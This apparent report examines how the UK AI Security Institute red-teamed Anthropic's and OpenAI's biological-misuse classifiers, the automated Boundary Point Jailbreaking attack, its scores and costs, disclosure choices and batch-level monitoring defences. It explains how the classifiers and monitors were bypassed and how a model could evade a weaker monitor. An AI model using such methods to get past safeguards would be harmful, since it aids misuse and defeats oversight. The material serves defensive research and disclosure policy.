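This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, and more capable models were slightly more resistant. With about 20 models, a correlation at least that strong would appear nearly one time in five if there were no real relationship. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in resistance, while GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionately more resistant. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently make them more resistant.

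The competition is limited evidence about biological misuse because it tested whether agents would break the rules of a job, often because of malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, rather than whether a classifier would block dangerous biology content. The weak link with intelligence makes intelligence a less likely explanation, but it does not prove that effort is what matters. The comparison within a single model is more direct evidence for effort.

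A smarter model can even be harder to protect. AISI gave the example of a model that can converse in a language or code that its weaker monitoring model does not understand. Unless the company also improves the monitor, an attacker can use that language or code to get past it.

Work on safeguards also achieves less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. AISI found that open-weight models could be jailbroken about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones. Leaving harmful material out of the training data showed some early promise, but AISI did not yet know how precisely this would work.

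AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, safeguards such as classifiers may therefore keep that ability out of general reach only until an open model catches up. AISI still considered the delay valuable because it gives governments and others time to prepare.

Davies did not think the closed models were close to secure either. He said that over two years, attackers had developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders made progress. He expected attacks to keep getting more complex wherever determined people had a reason to try.

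### Working with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

AISI learned much of what it knew about the strongest safeguards by helping to build them. In September 2025 both companies published accounts of this work. AISI also published a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, in which it said it aimed to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

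According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the biological work began in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the monitoring models' reasoning, which shows why a monitor flagged one answer and passed another. OpenAI switched off account bans so that testing could continue after repeated flags. The teams met roughly once a week, and AISI attacked prototypes again after OpenAI had strengthened them.

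AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the classifiers, which OpenAI retrained. Others described routes through the surrounding product by which harmful content could go in or come out unchecked. OpenAI closed these routes by changing the configuration. A better classifier would not have helped, because the content never reached it.

AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all, according to OpenAI's system card for the product. AISI also found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the monitor flagged the results of all but one, which got past every layer of protection.

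OpenAI reported AISI's view that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of flags. OpenAI argued that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. This is plausible, but it was not tested because bans were turned off. It also means that the system's security depended partly on detecting attackers, as well as on blocking each harmful exchange.

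Anthropic gave similar access, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic provided models with every level of protection, from none to full, along with documents on the design and its known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so unlike an ordinary attacker, they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to bypassing the classifiers.

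The testers found that false claims inserted into a request could mislead early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. They also found ways to disguise harmful content, which led to better detection. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem that Anthropic decided a patch could not solve, so it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic credited these findings to the two institutes together, so it is unclear which institute made each one. AISI's director, Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the biological testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

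Both companies also mentioned automated attacks, five months before AISI announced BPJ. OpenAI said AISI had used them to find some of its universal jailbreaks against the monitors. Anthropic said the government testers had built systems that improved an attack step by step, and had recently used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. These testers had inside access, so their success did not show that an outsider could do the same.

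## The February 2026 finding and its measured results

In the automated attacks of 2025, AISI's researchers had inside access that no ordinary attacker would have. They gave up most of that advantage with Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search that learns only from whether the system blocked each request. BPJ produces a piece of text that gets harmful questions past the classifier, including questions not used in the search.

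Six researchers at AISI, two of them also at the University of Oxford, wrote the technical paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it for its 2026 meeting. The researchers withheld some details and released none of the texts that worked on the companies' systems, but both companies have reproduced the attack with AISI's help.

### The systems and the questions

OpenAI and Anthropic keep changing their classifiers, so the dates of the tests matter. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the researchers attacked GPT-5's classifier as it stood on 6 and 7 November 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's Constitutional Classifiers as they stood on 27 November. Constitutional Classifiers also guarded Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers used Sonnet because it was faster and cheaper to query.

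The OpenAI target was an input classifier, which screens requests. AISI's claim about OpenAI covers only that classifier, not the other layers described in the company's system card. Against Anthropic's system, the text had to keep the classifiers from flagging both the question and the harmful answer.

The researchers measured success with long, detailed questions about biological misuse. Anthropic supplied the questions for Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, AISI wrote a separate set that clearly violated OpenAI's policies. The companies differ on which biology content they allow, and an answer that a company permits is not a failure of its safeguards.

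The researchers had used none of these questions in the search. They found that a search on a small number of questions produced a text that worked on a wide range of new ones. If they had graded only the questions they used to build the text, a high score might have meant that the text worked only on those questions.

A side experiment gave the same result. The researchers made a simple classifier by prompting a small OpenAI model, then ran the search on a single question from a public collection of harmful requests. As the text became more effective on that question, it also became more effective on the rest of the collection, including questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers do not know why this happens and list it as an open problem.

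AISI tested the companies' classifiers only on biological misuse, however. The jailbreaks still count as universal under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, which requires a strategy to work consistently on most of the target questions in one domain. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes universal jailbreaks more broadly, as exploits that consistently bypass a model's guardrails "across a wide range of areas", but Anthropic confirmed that BPJ would have met the programme's standard. The results do not show whether the same text would have worked on questions about chemical or nuclear weapons.

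### The scores

A grader gave each answer a rubric score for technical detail. Without an attack, the average was 0% on both systems.

| Measure | Anthropic's classifiers (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI's input classifier (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with BPJ | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 requests | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with BPJ and further prompting | 68% | – |
| Best score within 50 requests, with further prompting | 80.4% | – |
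| Requests used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |

The lower score against Anthropic's system, 25.5% compared with 75.6%, does not show that its defences were stronger. AISI used different questions for the two systems, and a harder set would lower the score even if the defences were equally good. The models also differ in what they know about biology and how fully they answer. Against Anthropic's system, the attack text had to get the answer past the defences as well as the question.

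Another reason for caution is that basic follow-up techniques, such as prompting the model again, raised the average for Sonnet 4.5 from 25.5% to 68%. Much of the detail missing from the first answers was therefore available to anyone who kept asking. The 25.5% figure alone might lead a reader to think the classifiers still withheld most of the dangerous information.

The AI Security Institute described these figures in its announcement only as average scores. According to the technical paper, they are averages over non-empty answers, which exclude requests that produced nothing. Suppose an attacker sends ten requests, six produce nothing, and the other four produce answers that score 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The average over non-empty answers is 70%, but if the six failures count as zero, the average is 28%.

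The average over non-empty answers is the more useful number for an attacker who wants information, because the attacker can easily recognise an empty answer and ask again. But it does not measure how often the jailbreak worked, which matters to the company because each blocked request is another chance to notice the attacker.

The best-of-50 figures are based on the highest score for each question within a budget of 50 requests. With the text alone, the budget covered 50 separate tries. With further prompting, each try took several requests, so the 80.4% comes from fewer than 50 tries. If each try took five requests, the budget would cover ten tries.

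The best-of-50 figures show what the model could be made to reveal, but AISI had a rubric for picking the best answer. A novice with 50 answers about a dangerous procedure would not know which was the most complete, so the average is a better guide to what a novice would get from any one answer. An expert might do better than the best single answer by combining details from several.

Anthropic's earlier tests counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. AISI's announcement gives no unguarded score for comparison, but no model can score above 100%, so the averages of 68% and 75.6% are more than half of any score an unguarded model could get. The 25.5% average is more than half only if an unguarded Sonnet 4.5 would have averaged less than 51%. By Anthropic's standard, the case against its system therefore depends largely on the results with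 further prompting.

A rubric score shows that an answer includes the required details, but the rest of the answer could still contain mistakes. Some earlier jailbreaks made models much less accurate, and companies could count that loss as a form of protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) measured the loss on five benchmarks for 28 jailbreaks of Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost 33.1% of its performance on average when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think.

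BPJ caused almost no loss in benchmark performance on the models guarded by classifiers. This fits how AISI used it, since the text only has to get past the classifier and the model can answer in ordinary language, whereas some older jailbreaks made the model write in riddles or code. The benchmarks measured general ability rather than dangerous biology, so they are indirect evidence about the answers AISI collected, but they make it unlikely that the jailbreak introduced many errors into those answers.

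### What each company confirmed as a first

People had found universal jailbreaks of each company's safeguards before BPJ. A participant in Anthropic's public challenge found one in February 2025, and AISI found others that year while working with both companies. Government testers with inside access had also carried out successful automated attacks.

The companies confirmed narrower claims. Anthropic told AISI that BPJ was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that BPJ was the first automated attack it knew of to succeed against GPT-5's input classifier "without relying on human seed attacks". OpenAI's statement does not rule out earlier successful automated attacks that started from a jailbreak written by a person.

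Both statements depend on what the companies knew, so a similar attack that someone had built and kept secret would not have affected either. The abstract on the ICML page for *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* keeps the claim about Constitutional Classifiers but omits the one about GPT-5, without explanation.

The attack was "fully automated" only in getting past the classifier. The researchers used a human-found jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals and did not try BPJ on those refusals. The published results therefore don't show whether BPJ could help against a model whose refusals were as hard to overcome as its classifiers.

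AISI compared the result with the record of human attackers, noting that Constitutional Classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. Those hours were from the February 2025 challenge, and by November the classifiers, the model and the subject had all changed. The comparison between 3,700 hours and $330 is therefore not controlled, and some of the difference could be due to the system rather than the attack.

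### What $330 pays for

The search against Anthropic's system cost about $330 for 660,000 requests, or a twentieth of a cent each. The search against OpenAI's cost $210 for 800,000 requests, or about a fortieth of a cent each. Anthropic's top bounty had once implied a rate of $520 an hour for a long jailbreak, and at that rate $330 would buy about 38 minutes of a skilled attacker's time.

These sums are too small to include salaries. AISI says that BPJ took months of research and development, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The published costs also cover only one successful search on each system, so they do not show how much the cost varies or how often a search fails.

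The months of research are mostly a one-time cost, however. If the research cost $100,000 and each search cost $330, the first jailbreak would cost $100,330, but the average over a hundred jailbreaks would be $1,330. When a company blocks one attack text, a human jailbreaker has to devise another, but someone with a working version of BPJ might only have to run the search again, unless the company had also made the search harder.

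BPJ looks less efficient when measured in requests than in dollars. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, people who attacked an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers found one jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions for roughly every 174,000 attempts, while BPJ used 660,000 requests to produce one. The systems and standards of success differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BPJ's advantage is saving human labour and that it may need more requests than people do.

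BPJ's search triggers a large number of flags. AISI developed and ran it on accounts exempt from bans and other enforcement. AISI says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account, and the paper lists this among the attack's limitations. An outsider would therefore have to pay for new accounts as well as requests, and keep the company from linking those accounts.

AISI's announcement does not include the number of requests the classifiers flagged. In an invented example where they flagged half of 660,000 requests and the company closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. A criminal group might manage that, but it would cost far more than $330, and thousands of new accounts sending similar requests would form a conspicuous pattern. This is why AISI recommends batch-level monitoring.

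The company could also detect the search by its speed. If all 800,000 requests to GPT-5 fell on 6 and 7 November, they averaged more than four a second. An attacker could slow down to look more like an ordinary customer, but at one request every ten seconds the same search would take about three months, and the company might well change its classifier in that time.

The finding about the classifiers stands despite the exemption from bans. AISI wanted to know whether a classifier that reveals only its verdict can keep out an automated attacker, and bans would have ended the experiment before AISI could find out. The classifier failed in both tests. Because of the exemption, however, AISI has not shown that an outsider could have carried out the whole attack unnoticed, and the low price is not an estimate of what that would cost.

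### The attackers these classifiers were meant to stop

As AISI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who would send fewer requests, spend less time on the attack and struggle to implement something like BPJ. A team of specialists with months to work and no risk of a ban is well outside that group, so its success does not show that the classifiers failed at the job they were built for.

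The weakness in this defence is that BPJ produces text, which its maker can sell or post online. Until the company notices and blocks the text, a buyer who also has a simple jailbreak for the model's refusals gets nearly the same access as the expert.

The design target is therefore a weaker excuse if skilled people share the jailbreaks they make. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, which is some evidence that skilled attackers were not giving their work to novices. But for most of that period a jailbreak took days of expert labour, and people may be more willing to share one that they can replace overnight.

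AISI also argues that BPJ exploits fundamental properties of defences built with machine learning, and so is not a single flaw that a company can patch. The researchers support this with a mathematical analysis, which shows that a search like BPJ can find jailbreaks in a simplified setting under fairly general conditions, and with their experiments on two companies' systems and the simple classifier they made themselves.

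The attack broke the simple classifier after 25,000 to 30,000 requests, while each commercial system withstood more than 20 times as many. The companies' work on their classifiers therefore probably made them harder to break, even with this attack, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different. The researchers did not test classifiers whose output for the same text varies widely between requests, so the claim about fundamental properties is less well supported for those.

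### Whether the result applies to Constitutional Classifiers++

The system that BPJ beat was probably not Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, between AISI's tests and the announcement. Readers in February could easily have assumed that it was, given the timing and the fact that the new system also guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the trial of Constitutional Classifiers++ on real traffic began on 1 December 2025, four days after the date AISI gives for the classifiers it attacked. AISI's announcement does not mention the new system, and its paper cites the original 2025 study when it describes the target.

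Anthropic wrote in January that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system. This is consistent with AISI's result because it concerns a different system and attacks by people. The red-teamers also made fewer than a third as many attempts as BPJ's search made against the older classifiers, so their failure is weak evidence about what an automated search would find.

Outside experts had broken the previous design, the two-stage cascade, with the help of automated tools. Those tools may have included BPJ or something like it, but this is a guess. Cunningham and colleagues thanked AISI, among others, for red-teaming versions of the system, but they did not name the experts or the tools.

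The May study of jailbroken models provides the closest evidence on whether BPJ beat Constitutional Classifiers++. It calls BPJ the strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers at the time and reports that it evaded them almost perfectly. Anthropic had had several months by then to deploy the new system, but the study's summary refers only to "deployed classifiers" without identifying the design. The study is good evidence that BPJ still worked against Anthropic's classifiers after the February announcement, at least under test conditions, but not that it had beaten the new system in particular.

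The new system's design gives reasons to expect either outcome. A text that gets past its separate classifier may not get past its probe, since the two tend to make different mistakes. But the attacker still learns whether each request was blocked, and the system still evaluates each exchange separately. BPJ doesn't require information about how the system decides what to block, so a better detector might lengthen the search without preventing its success.

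## Disclosure to the companies and the decision to publish

AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results at least six weeks before publishing them on 17 February 2026, so both companies knew by about 6 January. They had probably known about the testing for longer, since Anthropic supplied some of the questions and AISI used accounts exempt from bans, which presumably only the companies could arrange.

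Both companies then reproduced the attack with AISI's help, so they could test fixes against new attack texts as well as the one they had received. In the technical paper, AISI's researchers thank Anthropic for sharing early findings about defences, so work on fixes had begun before the public heard of the problem.

It is less clear how far that work had got. The AI Security Institute's announcement says both companies had developed measures specifically against BPJ, while the paper mentions only "active mitigation efforts". Neither describes the measures or reports a test of them, and the May 2026 study of jailbroken Claude models still found that BPJ evaded deployed classifiers almost perfectly. The measures may work outside the classifiers, for example by detecting the search and banning the accounts, and a test of the classifiers alone would not measure their effect. Either way, AISI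 published without waiting for a complete fix.

### What AISI withheld

AISI published the general idea of the method, a mathematical analysis and the results. It released no code and none of the texts that worked on the companies' systems, though the paper includes a text that beat the simple classifier the researchers had made for their own experiments. AISI also left out part of the method, which the announcement calls "some algorithmic details" and the paper calls "significant" ones.

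The researchers then tested whether leaving details out of the paper made a difference. They watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public version, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research and development. This is better than relying on their own impression, because people who know a method well are bad at judging what a reader could fill in. But in their statement on the paper's impact, they do not say how many engineers they watched, how long the engineers worked or how far they got.

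The other evidence is that a company researcher needed several weeks even with AISI's help. An outsider without that help would presumably need longer. Several weeks of expert work would stop a novice, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily manage it.

Both checks also measure only how much effort the first reproduction would take. If somebody rebuilds the attack and posts the code, everyone else can skip that work. Suppose 20 capable people read the paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of rebuilding the attack and posting the code within a year. The chance that at least one does is 64%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a method that is hard for any one reader to reproduce can still become public before long.

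### The reasons for publishing

AISI's researchers gave three reasons for thinking publication would do more good than harm. Nobody seems to have published a criticism of this decision, but there is a serious case for disclosing less.

The British government accepts a version of that case for software. In 2018 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, said it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds, because keeping some secret can serve national security better. The intelligence agencies make these decisions through the Equities Process. Nothing public indicates that anyone applied it to BPJ, which also differs from those cases because AISI had already told the affected companies. Still, the policy shows that a British public body does not have to publish every weakness it finds.

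AISI's first reason for publishing was that no single patch can remove the weakness, so defenders in many fields, including ones unrelated to jailbreaks, should know about it. But this could equally be a reason not to publish. A description of an attack that nobody can fully fix may stay useful to attackers for years, whereas one of a software bug does little harm once most users have installed the patch.

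The argument for publishing is stronger if many defenders need the warning. AISI could brief two companies privately, but could not easily brief everyone who relies on a classifier. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36%, about 95, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. A government institute could probably find someone to call at most of these companies, and few of them are likely to run models that could help with a biological weapon. But if AISI told hundreds of companies in private, the finding would probably leak.

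The second reason was that sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar approaches. Earlier work gives this some support. The researchers trace BPJ back to attacks on image classifiers, published since 2018, that also learned only from the classifier's final decision. Outside experts had also used automated tools to break one of Anthropic's designs before January 2026. However, AISI offered no evidence that a hostile group was working on anything like BPJ, and its own team had needed months.

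The second reason also applies only to attackers who could have invented BPJ themselves, and they gain the least from reading about it. Publication most helps attackers who could not have invented the method but could build it from a good description. AISI relied on withholding details, and on its finding that BPJ was difficult to reproduce, to guard against this group.

Finally, AISI wanted defenders to know what to build. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* concludes that companies need batch-level monitoring in addition to defences that judge each exchange on its own. If AISI had given that advice without explaining the attack, companies would have had to take its word before paying for new monitoring, and outside researchers would have had little to work with. The paper lists defences against BPJ as an open problem, and more people can work on it if they know roughly how the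 attack operates.

The decision to announce the result is therefore easier to defend than the decision to explain the idea behind it. Whether AISI should have explained the idea depends on how soon hostile attackers would have found it themselves, which AISI could only guess. The researchers making that guess also stood to gain a conference paper, and their impact statement mentions no outside review of the decision. They did discuss BPJ's implications with Kate S, an NCSC official whose surname the agency does not publish.

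### Borrowing from software security

Kate S had already considered how companies should handle reports of jailbreaks. In September 2025, Kate S and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far cyber security methods could help with weaknesses in AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's guidance for organisations that receive reports of software flaws. A current version, *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can help fix the problem.

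Kirk and Kate S suggested principles for programmes that collect jailbreak reports, with or without a reward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised companies to define clearly what counts as success, to address known weaknesses before launching a programme, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

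The comparison with software works well for the first steps. The finder privately tells people at the company who can act on the report, and they get some time before the public hears. AISI handled BPJ this way. A company that runs its own model has an advantage over most software makers, because a repaired classifier applies to every user at once, while a software patch helps only the customers who install it.

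One difficulty is that a jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability. The CVE programme, which keeps the standard international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. When a jailbroken model explains how to make a nerve agent, nobody has stolen data or damaged the system. A security team using this definition can reasonably say the report belongs with another department. In 2024 some researchers proposed the broader term "flaw" to cover any unexpected behaviour outside what a model's designers intended.

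Jailbreaks also differ from software bugs in how they can be repaired. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning models are products of their data rather than of a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A company may block one jailbreak while its model remains vulnerable to a reworded version or to a new text from BPJ.

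Someone who finds a software flaw usually keeps quiet until the company has released a patch or an agreed deadline has passed. AISI had no patch to wait for, so its six weeks of secrecy gave the companies a head start on a problem that would continue after publication. A longer delay might have given them time to build better monitoring, but it would also have left other defenders uninformed for longer.

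Jailbreak reports are also harder to check. A jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, and a company may need a biologist to decide whether the model's answer is dangerous. Because companies' rules differ, the same report can describe a serious failure at one company and normal behaviour at another. The evidence may include weapon instructions that the company has to store safely. Kirk and Kate S left open how to judge severity, how public a programme should be, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

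That last question matters for BPJ because it worked against two companies' systems. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Software security has institutions for such problems, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, which has taken reports of vulnerabilities and coordinated repairs among all the affected companies since 1988. AISI handled this coordination itself for BPJ.

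### Researchers without AISI's access

Most people who find a jailbreak have no working relationship with the companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that these people often have no safe way to report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well and have an interest in changing it.

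By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their reports against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme.

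Piao and colleagues' study of 264 vendors suggests that the problem extends beyond the largest companies. They found that 64% of the vendors had some channel for reports, but only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Someone with a jailbreak to report might therefore find where to send it but not know whether the company would consider it relevant.

If an outsider had discovered BPJ and reported it through Anthropic's bounty, the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would have barred the outsider from publishing without Anthropic's consent. Whether the outsider could legally tell OpenAI would also have been unclear. AISI could warn both companies and then the public, so BPJ is a poor guide to how an ordinary report would go.

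Non-disclosure agreements help keep attackers from learning about a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to agreements that never expire. They would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. AISI's publication roughly fits these terms, though it explained a new method as well as reporting that one existed.

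They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but they do not show that any company ignored a report for that reason, and an understaffed safety team might also leave reports unanswered.

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a particular bad answer but had no way to describe a jailbreak method. They reply to Google's argument that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. BPJ gives Google some support, since improving the classifiers may not be enough to stop it. But Anthropic and OpenAI began working on countermeasures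 within weeks of hearing about BPJ, so a report can be useful even when a full fix takes much longer.

Anthropic set up a separate, more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after US export controls led it to suspend the model in June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

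### A jailbreak withheld by its finder

Barton-Cooper faced a decision like AISI's, but without the backing of an institution. In September 2025, while producing training data for systems that monitor AI agents, Barton-Cooper realised that one of the prompts in use could become a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. In later tests on 23 models from seven developers, the nine most vulnerable models each gave fully compliant answers to at least 84% of 179 harmful requests. Several recent models, including Anthropic's, resisted the jailbreak completely.

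Barton-Cooper had planned to release the software that contained the original prompt, but instead kept the jailbreak private and sent it to the developers that could be reached. In 2026, Barton-Cooper published the test results with only a general account of how the jailbreak worked. AI safety institutes and affected companies could ask for a fuller version. Some developers fixed the problem, but others released new models without addressing it. Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

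AISI and Barton-Cooper both withheld anything that a reader could use immediately, but they differed in what they thought was safe to describe. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak combined techniques that other people had already published, so a general description added little to what attackers could find. AISI's method was new, and attackers might have learned something from even a partial description. But Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was a finished text that anyone could paste into a chatbot, so leaking it would have done more immediate harm than leaking BPJ's missing details.

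Keeping a jailbreak private also protects people only until somebody else finds it. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator independently developed a prompt based on similar ideas, used it on GPT-5.2 and published it. This gives some support to AISI's argument that others were probably working towards similar methods, although a prompt that takes an afternoon to write is much easier to rediscover than a method that took months.

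Barton-Cooper thought it was a sign of a deeper problem that an independent researcher had to decide alone what was safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would take reports year-round, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. It would then help the finder publish after a limited delay. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. This is a first step towards the clearing house, but the companies do not have to respond to the reports.

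## Monitoring across many requests as a defence

A single-interaction defence judges each exchange on its own, so it treats an attacker who has had 300,000 requests blocked the same as a customer who has just signed up. AISI's main recommendation after the BPJ tests was that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts, which it calls batch-level monitoring. The flags that BPJ's search triggers are the most obvious such pattern.

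AISI's paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* says only that batch-level systems "may be able to detect" the flags and other patterns in the requests. Most of the published evidence on whether a working monitor would notice them in time, without also catching many innocent people, comes from other researchers.

### What a company can look for

The simplest method is to count the flags on each account and act when there are too many. The AI Security Institute cites account bans as an example of the monitoring it recommends. Since a banned attacker can open another account, a company can also compare requests for similarity and link accounts that send related requests or share timing and network routing patterns. It can also review stored traffic later, with more time and computing power for each case than a live check allows.

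OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that an account that passes a set level of risk may get a closer automated review, and in some cases a human one. OpenAI may then suspend or ban the account, or it may instead monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or cut off advanced biology or cyber help.

Counting flags works best while the attacker is still searching. A finished BPJ text gets past the classifier, so the flags largely stop just as the attack becomes dangerous. The company then needs another sign, such as the same odd passage appearing in requests from many accounts.

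### A worked example

Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests, which is about the share of real traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged in its trial. An ordinary account that sends 2,000 requests then expects one flag. If the flags are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of ten or more is:

*P*(10 or more) = *e*⁻¹ × (1/10! + 1/11! + …) ≈ 0.00000011

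That is about one in nine million. A company with a million such accounts could ban every account that reached ten flags and would probably ban nobody by mistake. An attacker whose requests were blocked half the time would reach ten flags after about 20 requests.

Flags cluster among people whose work resembles the forbidden subject, such as biologists and security workers, so they are not independent. The table compares accounts with different false-positive rates, each sending 2,000 harmless requests. The two higher rates are invented.

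| Account | False-positive rate | Expected flags | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 0.05% | 1 | 1 in 9 million | Negligible |
| Biologist or security worker | 0.5% | 10 | 54% | 1 in 4 million |
| Specialist very close to the forbidden subject | 2% | 40 | Over 99% | 96% |

If 1% of the million accounts belonged to people in the middle row, a ban at ten flags would affect about 5,400 of them. Raising the threshold to 30 would spare almost all of these people, but it would still ban most of the specialists in the bottom row, who may have the best reasons to ask. It would also allow attackers three times as many flags per account. On the earlier assumption that the classifier flags half of BPJ's requests, an attacker would lose 11,000 accounts instead of 33,000.

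Flags also cluster for ordinary reasons. A customer's software may automatically resend a blocked request, turning one mistaken flag into ten, so it makes sense to count repeated requests only once. An account that sends 20,000 harmless requests would get ten flags on average at the usual rate, so the company also has to consider volume. And one account may belong to a business with thousands of users. OpenAI lets these customers attach a "safety identifier" to each user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

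No single threshold suits every user, so a high count should be treated as grounds for review rather than proof of guilt. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work, so it has expanded its trusted-access programmes. Security workers can verify their identity to get more help with sensitive tasks, and life-science organisations can apply for a similar programme. OpenAI still monitors these users, but it can now take into account who they are when judging their requests.

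### Systems that remember past requests

Researchers call a defence stateful if it uses earlier requests to judge the current one. The idea predates chatbots. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe its development for image classifiers, where an attacker makes many small changes to a picture until the system misidentifies it. An early design looked for accounts that sent many similar pictures, but an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compared each picture with a database of past pictures from all accounts.

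Similarity is an imperfect sign of an attack, however. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures for innocent reasons. Thoroughly comparing every picture with every other would also take too much computing, so these systems use quick approximations. These can measure similarity wrongly, and an attacker can exploit the errors.

Lee and colleagues therefore also used the pattern of the classifier's scores over time. In an automated attack, each request depends on the results of earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern that unrelated pictures lack. The company can see those scores even when the attacker sees only a verdict. In one test, their system detected all the attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, while another leading system detected 97% with a false-positive rate of 42%. The attacks they tested included the Boundary Attack, which AISI's researchers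 identify as the earlier method most similar to BPJ. These results are encouraging, but they come from pictures rather than text, and a 6% false-positive rate would be far too high for automatic bans on a service with millions of users.

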